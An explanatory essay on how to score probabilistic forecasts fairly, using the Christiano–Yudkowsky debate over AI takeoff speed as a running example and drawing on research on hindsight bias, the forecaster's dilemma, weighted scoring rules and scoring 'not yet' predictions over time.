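### What one surprising paper can earn

We can't calculate how many bits Yudkowsky gained from EfficientZero, because he never gave a probability for it, but we can set an upper limit. If Christiano gave such an event 10%, a rival who had been certain of it would outscore him by only log₂ (1 / 0.10) = 3.3 bits. A more realistic rival would gain less, and would lose bits to Christiano whenever nothing unusual happened.

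| Rival's probability | Gain if it happens (bits) | Loss if it doesn't (bits) | Share of such events needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.17 | 15% |
| 30% | 1.6 | 0.36 | 19% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 0.85 | 27% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50% |

Christiano insisted that anyone who counts EfficientZero against him must also count cases where researchers made only modest progress on a benchmark. A rival who would have given such a result a 50% chance outscores him only if more than a quarter of comparable projects succeed as dramatically.

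When Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 26 November, Christiano listed three things in his favour. The gain was much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, DeepMind had similar results, and DeepMind had apparently not cared much about the measure. Christiano said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if only one of these had been true, so he should get some credit when two or more were true, even though that outcome looks boring.

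The argument is sound, because each person's probabilities must add up to one. Suppose Christiano had given 80% to at least two of the three being true, and Yudkowsky 60%. Christiano would gain 0.4 bits on Yudkowsky if that happened, and Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit on Christiano if it didn't. But Christiano drew up the list after he knew the answers, which weakens the argument. Earlier in the month he had put only about 50% on people at DeepMind finding the benchmark uninteresting.

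Yudkowsky conceded a "Bayes point" anyway, and said he had rushed in with exciting news without allowing for the way authors present their results. But he added that even jerky progress must look slow almost all the time. If progress were jerky, Christiano would win a little most weeks, and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose Yudkowsky gives a jump a 1.3% chance each week, or about one every 18 months, and Christiano gives it 0.3%. Christiano gains 0.015 bits in a quiet week, or 1.1 bits in 18 months, and Yudkowsky gains 2.1 bits from a jump. If jumps do come every 18 months, Yudkowsky gains about 1 bit net per jump and reaches odds of 10 to 1 in his favor after about five years. If Christiano's rate is right, he needs about eight years on average to reach the same odds in his own favor. Yudkowsky's description is therefore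 quite consistent, but the quiet weeks have to be scored as well as the jumps.

### Naming the curve in advance

Yudkowsky had complained about people finding smooth measures in hindsight, and he said there would be such a measure when the world ends too. Christiano answered that, if so, a gradualist should be able to name such measures in advance and should give each a higher probability of staying smooth than Yudkowsky would.

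Both points are right, and naming a smooth curve beforehand deserves much more credit than finding one afterwards. Suppose a technology has ten independent measures. A gradualist gives each a 70% chance of staying smooth, and a rival gives each 30%. If the gradualist searches afterwards and finds one that stayed smooth, he earns only 0.04 bits, because even the rival gave a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% that at least one would. If he had named that measure beforehand, he would have earned log₂(0.7 / 0.3) = 1.2 bits.

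Whether a field was crowded depends on how it is defined, and that definition can also be adjusted to fit the outcome. A commenter on Christiano and Yudkowsky's exchange pointed out that few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers came along, but that flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Christiano replied that he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing methods on a task people care about a lot, even one as broad as making money. He defines the field by the task instead of the technique, which makes his claim much easier to test.

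Yudkowsky also saw that any exemption has to apply to evidence on both sides. If EfficientZero barely counts against Christiano because few people worked on the problem and little money depended on it, then smooth progress on other unprofitable benchmarks should barely count in his favour. Christiano said only that most things people work on a lot improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions. But he accepted that his view depends on world-changing AI coming from a crowded area. He expected that area to have far more people and money than language modelling had in 2021, and said that big AI applications from clever insights in uncrowded areas would seriously challenge his view.

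Christiano could also publish forecasts without an opponent, as Yudkowsky suggested. Christiano thought most of them would be modest disagreements that would not look bold, but they could still be scored if someone later found a rival forecast. If he published 90% for some outcome and a crowd forecast from the same month said 60%, he would score log₂ (0.90 / 0.60) = 0.58 bits more than the crowd if it happened. The rival forecast must date from before the outcome, so a critic who only says afterwards that it was obvious has no forecast to compare with his.

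### AlphaGo and GPT-3

Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had caught gradualists "flatfooted" just as AlphaGo had. Christiano replied that he had probably been less surprised by AlphaGo and GPT-3 than Yudkowsky had been.

Christiano said that in 2013 he had extended the trend in Go programs and expected them to beat the best humans within a few years. The trend line reached expert level in 2017 or 2018, a year or two after AlphaGo did. Christiano believed that Yudkowsky had thought this outcome less likely because Yudkowsky expected it to require a new insight. Yudkowsky has said that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its gains. In January 2016 he called it a break of at least a decade from the trend.

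Yudkowsky and Christiano were partly talking about different rivals. Yudkowsky later explained that he had in mind the view of Robin Hanson, whom he had debated in 2008. Yudkowsky could have done better than Hanson but worse than Christiano on AlphaGo.

How much credit a forecaster gets also depends on the question. Christiano recalled that Yudkowsky had been fairly confident AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol would end 5–0 one way or the other. AlphaGo won 4–1, so a forecaster who put most of their probability on the two sweeps would have done badly on the exact match score, even if they had done well on the winner.

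Christiano said that in discussions at OpenAI he had given at least a 25% chance that making language models larger would work as well as it did with GPT-3. He inferred from Yudkowsky's sceptical public remarks that Yudkowsky's probability was lower. GPT-3 surprised Christiano too, but he would still be ahead by 1.3 bits if Yudkowsky's probability was 10%. If it was 40%, he would be behind by 0.7 bits. Christiano admitted that none of this should convince other people, since he had not published the forecasts.

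### Hindsight bias

Even honest people are bad at recalling what they used to expect. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) describes the classic experiments. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes for each. He told some students nothing about the outcome and told others that a particular one had happened, which was usually false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

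In one comparison, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who thought it had happened gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, students gave an outcome a higher probability after hearing that it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. When Fischhoff told other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Students who had to guess what uninformed people had said were 8.7 points too high, so anyone reconstructing a rival's forecast may make the same mistake.

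A doubling of the odds is large compared with the score differences in this dispute. Someone who gave an event 10% would remember giving it 18%, and would seem to be 0.86 bits ahead of a rival who had written down 10%. Someone who had really given it 20% would be only 1 bit ahead of the same rival.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Later, without warning, they asked the students to recall their answers. About three-quarters of the students tended to remember too high a probability for events they believed had happened (67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months). Only 57% tended to remember too low a probability for events they believed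 had not happened. If the same is true of technology, people exaggerate their foresight more for the jumps than for the quiet years.

Later studies suggest that hindsight bias is real but fairly modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they considered small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, because a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists a 2021 study of 890 people that found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed attempts from 2024 and 2025.

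Yudkowsky knew this research well and had described the Gurkha experiment in *Hindsight bias*. Christiano said he wanted to bet in advance partly because of his own hindsight bias. He said he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view and saw more against it, but could not be sure he was judging either fairly.

### Unremarkable to whom?

Without a record from the rival, a judge can compare a forecast with some other baseline. Metaculus publishes two scores that show how much the choice matters. Leaving aside the averaging over the time a question is open, the baseline score on a yes-or-no question is

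100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who always says 50% gets zero. The peer score is the forecaster's average head-to-head score (100 times the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio) against all the others. The table scores A and B separately against a crowd in which everyone says there is a 5% chance of a jump.

| | No jump | Jump |
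|---|---|---|
| A's baseline score (5% for a jump) | +93 | −332 |
| B's baseline score (20% for a jump) | +68 | −132 |
| A's peer score | 0 | 0 |
| B's peer score | −17 | +139 |

In a quiet year, A and B both get high baseline scores, mostly because the question was easy. After a jump, B gets an excellent peer score for having given the jump four times the crowd's probability, but still gets a bad baseline score.

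A trend line with a realistic spread around it can also serve as a baseline. Comparing a forecaster with the trend line helps show whether human judgement adds anything to it, while comparing them with a crowd helps show whether they know something that others don't. To choose between Christiano and Yudkowsky, a judge needs both of their forecasts. Suppose Christiano and the crowd both give an on-trend year a 90% chance, and Yudkowsky gives it 70%. If the year is on trend, Christiano gains 0.36 bits relative to Yudkowsky and none relative to the crowd.

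Some people judge a forecast by whether the crowd later moves toward it, as if the crowd's estimate were the outcome. In 2022 the Metaculus estimate for the arrival of general AI moved from 2052 to 2035, and Yudkowsky's defenders noted that he had already expected it well before 2050. A critic objected that he had given no scorable probabilities. One defender thought the shift still justified a small update in his favor, which seems fair. But a crowd can move in the wrong direction, and "well before 2050" leaves unclear how much probability he gave to any particular year.

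### Can a view earn credit from the past?

Both sides also claim support from events that everyone already knew about. Philosophers distinguish between predicting a result and accommodating it, which means building a theory to fit a result already known. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table for undiscovered elements, and chemists found one of them, gallium, in 1875. Many people find this more impressive than the table's fit to the elements he already knew. But astronomers had known about an odd drift in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general relativity explained it in 1915, and physicists still regard the explanation as strong evidence because Einstein had no adjustable number he could use to force the fit.

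The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that prediction matters mainly because it protects against overfitting, or adjusting a theory so closely to known data that it does badly on new data. This agrees with the likelihood rule, in which the date of the event does not affect the ratio, but the probability must come from the theory as it stood before anyone adjusted it to fit the event.

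Suppose a gradualist thinks Go was equally likely to be a crowded or an uncrowded field. They give a jump a 5% chance if it was crowded and a 40% chance if it wasn't, so their overall forecast is 22.5%. After a jump, they should become 89% confident that the field was uncrowded, and can reasonably use that lesson in future forecasts. But their credit for the jump itself depends on the 22.5%, because claiming 40% would use the jump twice, first to infer that the field was uncrowded and then to score the forecast.

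Yudkowsky's main example from the past is the rise of humans. Christiano agreed that this looked more like Yudkowsky's account of AI than his own, but he didn't find it persuasive, partly because companies can pool money and people in large coalitions and evolution has nothing similar. Both men knew about humans before they formed their theories, so it is hard to say how probable the rise of humans would have been under either theory.

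Facts that neither side has looked up avoid this difficulty, however old they are. Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to such a test when Yudkowsky suggested looking for a disagreement about the past, where they could check details that neither knew yet. Christiano claimed that a human brain adapted to an elephant's body would beat real elephants without using tools. Yudkowsky found this strange and thought it might be an important source of their disagreement. Nobody can run that experiment, but Christiano also predicted that experts on animal intelligence would rate human brains far above other animals' brains for dexterity and movement, which someone could check by asking them. He excluded experts with an obvious bias in favour of animals, so he and Yudkowsky would have to agree on whom to ask before hearing the answers.

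## What goes wrong when only the jumps are scored?

After a crash or a breakthrough, people usually ask who predicted it. This leaves out the periods without a jump, which are the only times when someone who always predicts a jump is wrong.

Suppose a judge follows 100 fields for a year. In 80 of them the true chance of a jump is 5%, and in the other 20 it is 30%. We expect about ten jumps, four in the first group and six in the second. An ideal forecaster knows these chances and reports them. Forecaster D gives every field a 90% chance of a jump.

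| | Average on the ten jumps | Average on all 100 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal forecaster's Brier score | 0.655 | 0.080 |
| D's Brier score | 0.010 | 0.730 |
| Ideal forecaster's log score | −2.77 | −0.41 |
| D's log score | −0.15 | −3.00 |

D does very well when only the jumps are scored, even though its forecasts are very poor overall. If "calling" a jump means giving it a probability above 50%, D called all ten and the ideal forecaster called none. The Brier and log scores are proper only if the judge applies them to every case. If the judge scores only the fields that jumped, the best strategy is to give every field a 100% chance of a jump.

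Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Whenever the public is paying attention, forecasters look foolish if they report what they believe, but they can look wise by exaggerating. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. An Italian court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison over their failure to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

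### Why good forecasts look bad on extreme cases

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the dilemma with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can see in advance, which accounts for a third of the variance, and a part that nobody can see. The "perfect" forecaster centres a bell curve on the visible part. The "unconditional" forecaster ignores the visible part and gives the same wide curve every time. The "extremist" shifts the perfect forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. The table gives each forecaster's average CRPS (a score for forecasts of a number, where lower is better).

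| Forecaster | All outcomes | Outcomes in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The log score gives the same reversal, and the cases where the outcome was 2 show why. Luck usually contributes a lot to outcomes that high, so the visible part averages only 0.67 in these cases, and the perfect forecast is 1.33 too low on average. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, only 1.17 too high. The perfect forecaster was right not to predict luck, but a judge who picks out the lucky cases will see only that the forecasts were too low.

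If the visible part accounted for 90% of the variance instead, the perfect forecaster would win easily, averaging 1.8 in those cases against the extremist's 4.3. The dilemma is therefore worst when events are hard to predict, as the timing of jumps is on the jump view.

The same thing happens in shops. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a store that runs out of strawberries by midday, where the manager wants to know whether the forecast was good. On days when the store sells out, even a well-calibrated forecast will usually have been too low, so a manager who reviews only those days will push the forecaster to exaggerate.

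Lerch and colleagues found the dilemma in real data too. They compared four statistical models that forecast American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The best was a flexible model whose coefficients and uncertainty could change over time. It scored better than a simpler version with fixed coefficients in all eight comparisons, which covered two variables, two scoring rules, and forecasts for the current quarter and three quarters later. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the quarters with very low growth or very high inflation, about a tenth of the total, the simpler model scored better in all eight. On the high-inflation quarters, every model also appeared to forecast better three quarters in advance than in the quarter itself, which makes little sense.

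A judge can safely sort cases by the forecast instead of by the outcome. When D forecast a 90% chance of a jump, one followed only 10% of the time, which shows that D's forecasts were much too high. The ideal forecaster gave a 30% chance in 20 fields, and there were six jumps, which matches the forecast.

### The economists who called extreme outcomes

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, examined whether people who call dramatic events have good records otherwise. They used the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasts, which asked about 50 economists for predictions every six months. According to Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, they used the surveys from July 2002 to July 2005, and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. They compared the number of extreme outcomes each economist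 had called correctly with that economist's accuracy on all the forecasts.

Economists who were better at predicting extremes were worse overall. The one with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst record of all, with an average error of 41.5% compared with 17.4% for the others (Denrell, 2013, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*). Sung Won Sohn came first in the survey after predicting unusually high inflation for 2005. He based that prediction partly on meeting a manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

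Denrell and Fang explain this with a model of forecasting, which they also tested in two laboratory experiments. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a striking piece of evidence predict them often and are sometimes right. In the interview, Denrell concluded that one successful bold prediction is no sign of competence, and that even two are more likely to be a fluke.

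That goes too far if we know how many bold predictions the person made. Suppose skilled forecasters predict a jump in 2% of cases and are right half the time, while reckless ones predict a jump in 50% of cases and are right 5% of the time. Skilled forecasters then correctly predict a jump in 1% of cases and reckless ones in 2.5%. If we only know that someone correctly predicted a particular jump, the odds shift 2.5 to 1 towards reckless. But if we have all their predictions, each predicted jump that happens shifts the odds 10 to 1 towards skilled (0.50 / 0.05), and each one that doesn't shifts them 1.9 to 1 towards reckless (0.95 / 0.50).

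The survey also collected only single numbers, so we cannot tell whether an economist who predicted 4% inflation was sure of it or thought it barely more likely than 3%.

Selecting only the failures is no fairer. Keohane lists three bad predictions by Nouriel Roubini, the economist who became famous for warning in 2006 of the coming recession. One was that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year near $80. A journalist looking for mistakes can find three in almost anyone's record, though, and Roubini's overall accuracy depends on all the predictions he made.

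### Stressing the jumps without rewarding alarmists

Many people care more about jumps than about ordinary years, and may want a score that reflects this. The obvious method is to multiply the score by a larger number when a jump happens. Gneiting and Ranjan showed in 2011 that this makes a proper rule improper. If jumps count *k* times as much as other outcomes, a forecaster who believes that the chance of a jump is *q* does best to report

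*kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*).

With *k* = 10, someone who believes the probability is 5% should report 34%. Scoring only the jumps is the limit as *k* goes to infinity, where the best report is always 100%.

The repair is to attach the weights to questions rather than to outcomes. CRPS already adds up Brier scores for every threshold *y*, and Gneiting and Ranjan's threshold-weighted version gives each of those yes-or-no questions its own weight, *w*(*y*):

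twCRPS(*F*, *x*) = ∫ *w*(*y*) (*F*(*y*) − 1{*y* ≥ *x*})² d*y*.

As before, *x* is the outcome and *F* is the forecast. To stress jumps, the judge can set *w*(*y*) to 1 above a threshold *t* and 0 below it. A year without a jump still gets a score, because the forecaster had to answer the questions above *t* that year too, and one who predicted a jump got them wrong.

Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed a similar change to the log score in 2011, called the censored likelihood. If *f* is the forecaster's probability density and the weights lie between 0 and 1, the score (with higher scores better) is

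*w*(*x*) log₂ *f*(*x*) + (1 − *w*(*x*)) log₂(1 − ∫ *w*(*y*) *f*(*y*) d*y*).

With the same all-or-nothing weights, forecasters get their ordinary log score if the outcome is above *t*. Otherwise, they get the logarithm of the total probability they gave to outcomes at or below *t*, regardless of where in that range the outcome fell.

In the earlier forecasts of log growth, A used a narrow bell curve around 0.5, and B moved 5% of the probability to a wide curve around 1.5. Suppose D uses only the wide curve and the threshold is 1.0.

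| | twCRPS, growth 0.5 | twCRPS, growth 1.5 | Censored likelihood, growth 0.5 | Censored likelihood, growth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.00 | −70.1 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.467 | −0.06 | −4.6 |
| D | 0.298 | 0.113 | −2.66 | −0.3 |

D still scores best after a jump, but it is now penalized for every false alarm. If growth is 1.5 in one year out of 20 and 0.5 in the rest, the average twCRPS is 0.024 for B, 0.025 for A and 0.288 for D. On the censored likelihood, B averages −0.3, D −2.5 and A −3.5. A does worse than even the alarmist D because A's bell curve gives a jump of that size almost no probability.

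These scores also barely penalize vagueness about ordinary years. In an on-trend year, forecaster C, whose bell curve was three times as wide as A's, scores only 0.07 bits worse than A under the censored likelihood, compared with 1.58 bits worse under the ordinary log score. That is useful if the judge cares only about jumps, but it discards evidence about everything else.

Diks and his co-authors also proposed a "conditional likelihood", which divides the forecast density above the threshold by the total probability the forecaster gave to landing there. The score depends on what the forecaster expects a jump to look like, but not on how likely they thought one was. B and D would practically tie, so it would be a poor choice for this dispute.

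The judge has to fix the weights before the outcome is known. If growth turns out to be 0.7, A wins narrowly with the threshold at 1.0, but B wins with it at 0.6, with a twCRPS of 0.079 to A's 0.086. A judge who chose the threshold afterwards could therefore choose the winner. A judge who set a threshold only when something dramatic had happened would again be scoring only the jumps.

When Lerch and colleagues applied the weighted scores to their simulation, the perfect forecaster came first again and the extremist last. In the economic data, the flexible model again did best in most comparisons, though the differences were less statistically clear than with the ordinary CRPS.

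### Weather forecasts

Most of the recent work on scoring extremes comes from meteorology, where AI models now compete with physics-based models. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) compares the two on heavy rain, using the threshold-weighted CRPS to avoid the forecaster's dilemma. It also cites an earlier comparison in which human meteorologists outperformed automated forecasts on temperature extremes once the score emphasized those extremes.

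AI weather models often produce a single number, and many are trained to minimise squared error, so scoring by squared error favours them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) therefore converts every model's past forecasts into probabilities in the same way before applying the weighted score. The average score includes days without extreme weather. Because the conversion removes each model's consistent biases, the result shows how good the forecasts could be after correction, which may be better than the forecasts the public received.

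A record temperature for January would be ordinary in July, so the threshold for an extreme has to vary. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) subtracts each case's threshold from the forecast and the outcome and scores the differences, so that the same rule applies to every case. Technology forecasts would raise the same problem, and a judge following 50 technologies could use the same method with a separate threshold for each trend.

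Researchers also use the weighted scores to train forecasting models. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) does this for high winds. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) adds a multiple of the weighted score to the ordinary one, so that the model is still penalized for errors on typical days.

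### Is weighting worth it?

Someone who wants to know which forecaster is right may not need the weights. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that if one of two fully specified distributions is true, the likelihood ratio on all the data gives the most powerful test of which one it is. Discarding the detail of ordinary years can only lose evidence. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on the ordinary log score usually did at least as well as tests based on weighted scores.

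Lerch and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the true distribution had a fat upper tail. Each test compared a forecast that was half right about the tail with one that had a thin tail. As they raised the threshold, the weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood increasingly favoured the thin-tailed forecast. With only 100 observations, hardly any were above a very high threshold, and when none are, the forecaster who gave that region the least probability automatically gets the best score. If only the tail is scored, A will therefore beat B in any period without jumps, and B will have no chance to catch up in ordinary years.

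### What no score can show about tails

Two people might agree about how often jumps happen but disagree about how large the largest could be. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no proper scoring rule, weighted or unweighted, can reliably settle this disagreement.

They take any forecast and replace a tiny share of it with a forecast that has a much fatter tail. Far enough out, the fat-tailed part dominates however small its share, so the new forecast also has a fat tail. But as the share shrinks towards zero, so does the difference between the expected scores of the original and new forecasts.

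Suppose A's curve is the truth, and a rival mixes in the wide curve with a weight of one in a million. The rival gives growth of 1.5 a density about a thousand trillion times A's, but scores only about 0.0000014 bits a year worse than A on average. At that rate, A would need more than two million years to get 10 to 1 ahead.

Asking forecasters directly about the extremes doesn't help, because Brehmer and Strokorb showed that no scoring function can reward honest answers to "what is the largest possible value?" or "how quickly does the tail thin out?" Scoring functions can reward honest answers to less extreme questions, such as what level of growth has a 5% chance of being exceeded. A judge can also score the average size of the outcomes beyond that level, if the forecaster reports both the level and the average. Even then, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026)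 notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples.

A judge can still compare A with B despite the theorem, because B's wide curve has a weight of 5%, which is large enough to matter within a few decades. But the theorem does rule out using forecast scores to test a claim such as "there is no natural limit to how large a jump can be".

### Taleb, Tetlock and the events that matter most

The essayist and former options trader Nassim Taleb has a more basic objection to forecasting contests. He thinks accuracy on yes-or-no questions is weak evidence of how well someone will cope with the world, because most of the harm or gain may come from a few rare events. He wrote a paper on the subject in 2013 with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, but they later disagreed in public.

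In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who tells the boss that the market will go up. The boss is furious to find that the trader has bet on a fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent if, for example, the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%. It will probably rise, but the average change is a loss of 1.1%. Similarly, a large enough payoff from success can justify investing in a company that will almost certainly fail.

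Taleb also objects to questions about whether there will be a "collapse" or a "disaster". He compares them to health insurance that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. Ignoring size would do little harm if all disasters were similarly large. With a thin-tailed distribution such as a bell curve, events beyond a high threshold are usually only just beyond it. But under a power law, the chance of an event larger than *K* is proportional to *K*^(−α), and the average size of the events beyond *K* is α / (α − 1) times *K*. That average is twice the threshold when α = 2, and 7.7 times the threshold when α = 1.15, the value in one of Taleb's illustrations.

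One reply is to score forecasts at many thresholds instead of one, as CRPS does. Taleb answers that matching an open-ended loss would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets. How much this matters depends on α, which measures how quickly the tail thins out. If the smallest event has size 1 and α is 2, events larger than 1,000 contribute only 0.1% of the expected harm, and a judge can safely ignore thresholds above that. If α is 1.15, only about one event in 2,800 is that large, but such events contribute 35% of the expected harm. Brehmer and Strokorb showed that α is one of the quantities that cannot be checked with any score.

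Taleb concludes that a good record on yes-or-no questions does not lead to good results in practice, and that under some distributions it may be a bad sign. His book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats the argument and adds that the scores used in some well-known contests for forecasting numbers are closer to real-world stakes than the Brier score is.

Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied in 2022 to a later version of the criticism, which Taleb had written with Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo. They said the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions that would resolve soon, and were never meant to put a value on extreme risks. They considered the two programmes complementary, because they wanted to catch real events with few false alarms, while Taleb and his co-authors would accept many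 false alarms to avoid ruin. They also asked how anyone could justify expensive precautions against a rare event without at least a tacit judgement of its probability. But they conceded it was unclear how much their methods improve judgements about rare events with enormous consequences.

That concession is important because a tournament can show that someone distinguishes 5% chances from 20% chances, but it would take thousands of questions to show that they can distinguish one in 300 from one in 3,000. Still, Taleb's argument gives no reason to think D is a better guide than B. It shows that a small probability can matter a great deal, which makes it more important to know whether that probability is 0.1% or 1%.

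### Weighting by stakes

A judge could also score forecasters by the losses their advice would have caused. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* describes several proposals to adapt proper scoring rules to the losses from different errors, or to what a particular decision maker values.

Suppose a company can prepare for a jump each year for $1 million, and loses $10 million if a jump happens when it is unprepared. It should prepare whenever the chance of a jump that year is above 10%. It never prepares if it listens to A, who says 5%, and always prepares if it listens to B, who says 20%. Over 100 years with five jumps, A's advice costs $50 million and B's costs $100 million. With 20 jumps, A's costs $200 million and B's still costs $100 million.

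This rule is proper but not strictly proper. D's 90% leads to the same decisions as B's 20%, so the two always tie. If an unprepared company would lose $100 million, A's 5% also justifies preparing, so all three tie. Raising the stakes can therefore make a disagreement about jumps irrelevant to the decision.

The ordinary scores are averages over many such decisions. Suppose some companies would all lose the same amount from a jump they hadn't prepared for, but their costs of preparing range evenly from nothing to the full loss. If the full loss is 1, their average regret (what they lose compared with perfect foresight) is exactly half the forecaster's Brier score. The log score comes from the same calculation with far more weight on companies whose preparation costs are close to either end of the range. Companies near the bottom can protect themselves cheaply against a rare disaster, so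 the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% forecast matters to them. The log score therefore stresses rare, costly events more than the Brier score does, without any special weights.

The judge can also give some questions in a batch more weight than others. If the judge fixes the weights in advance, an honest report is still the best answer to each question. But unequal weights make the total depend on fewer outcomes. If 19 questions have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the weighted average is about as noisy as an average of 1.4 equally weighted questions.

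The stakes of an event do not affect how much evidence it gives about which forecaster is right. If B gave a jump four times the probability that A did, the jump is two bits of evidence for B over A, whether it costs a dollar or a trillion. In Yudkowsky's story, nearly all the harm comes from one event that would leave nobody alive to score the forecasts, so any evidence for or against his view must come from questions with much lower stakes.

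## How should "not yet" be scored, year after year?

In 2021 Yudkowsky complained about sceptics who say confidently that AI will not do a particular thing in the next 5, 10 or 20 years. A thing can happen for the first time in only one year, so sceptics who say "not yet" every year are right in most years, whether or not they know much. He thought they often kept saying this until about two years before it happened. He had once asked a group of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them named a certain level of performance on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. AI reached that level in the third year.

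### Right in every year but one

Counting correct answers doesn't work here, because someone who says "not this year" every year until the event comes in year 15 has been right 14 times out of 15. To score them fairly, a judge needs their hazard for each year, which is the probability they give to the event happening that year if it has not happened yet. If a sceptic is 90% sure that something will not happen within five years, and gives each year the same hazard, that hazard is about 2% a year, because 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

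Suppose one forecaster gives the event a 2% chance each year and another gives it 15%. Each year without the event, the 2% forecaster gains log₂ (0.98 / 0.85) = 0.205 bits on the other. When the event comes, the 15% forecaster gains log₂ (0.15 / 0.02) = 2.9 bits. It takes about 14 years without the event to build a lead of 2.9 bits, so the two break even if the event comes in about year 15.

| Year of the event | Probability from the 2% forecaster | Probability from the 15% forecaster | Final lead |
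|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 15.0% | 2.9 bits for 15% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 7.8% | 2.1 bits for 15% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 1.1 bits for 15% |
| 15 | 1.5% | 1.5% | about even |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 1.0 bits for 2% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 3.0 bits for 2% |

The middle columns give the probability that each forecaster implicitly gave, at the start, to the event coming in exactly that year. For the event to come in year 5, four years must pass without it, so the 2% forecaster's probability is 0.98⁴ × 0.02 = 1.8%. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding up the yearly scores gives the log score of the whole forecast over dates. This also holds when the hazard changes from year to year. *Continuous and Discrete-Time Survival Prediction with Neural Networks* (2019) credits Brown (1975) with this discovery. A judge can therefore score "not yet" every year without a new rule, and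 the sceptic gets a small credit for each quiet year and one large penalty when the event comes.

The table also shows how little a single milestone can settle. The 15% forecaster can never gain more than 2.9 bits from it, while the 2% forecaster's lead grows for as long as nothing happens. If the true hazard is 15%, the 15% forecaster has a 91% chance of finishing ahead, but the average lead is only 1.7 bits. If the true hazard is 2%, the event still has a 26% chance of coming in the first 15 years, in which case the 15% forecaster wins. As with jumps, it takes a batch of milestones to distinguish the forecasters much more reliably.

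### How far ahead can anyone say "no"?

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone's "Nope Vision", the ability to say what won't happen, reaches further than about two years, except in the clearest cases. Christiano had just called an advance in AI theorem proving very unlikely within about four years, and Yudkowsky asked whether he expected to change his mind more than four years before it happened. Christiano replied that how far ahead he could be pessimistic depended on how long and robust a trend he was extrapolating. He thought theorem proving offered little to extrapolate from, since nobody had invested much in it and plenty of easy improvements probably remained. He expected to become less confident as the programs got closer to the goal. But if spending rose from $1 million to $1 billion and they were still far from it, he might become much more confident, because further progress would then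 be easier to predict.

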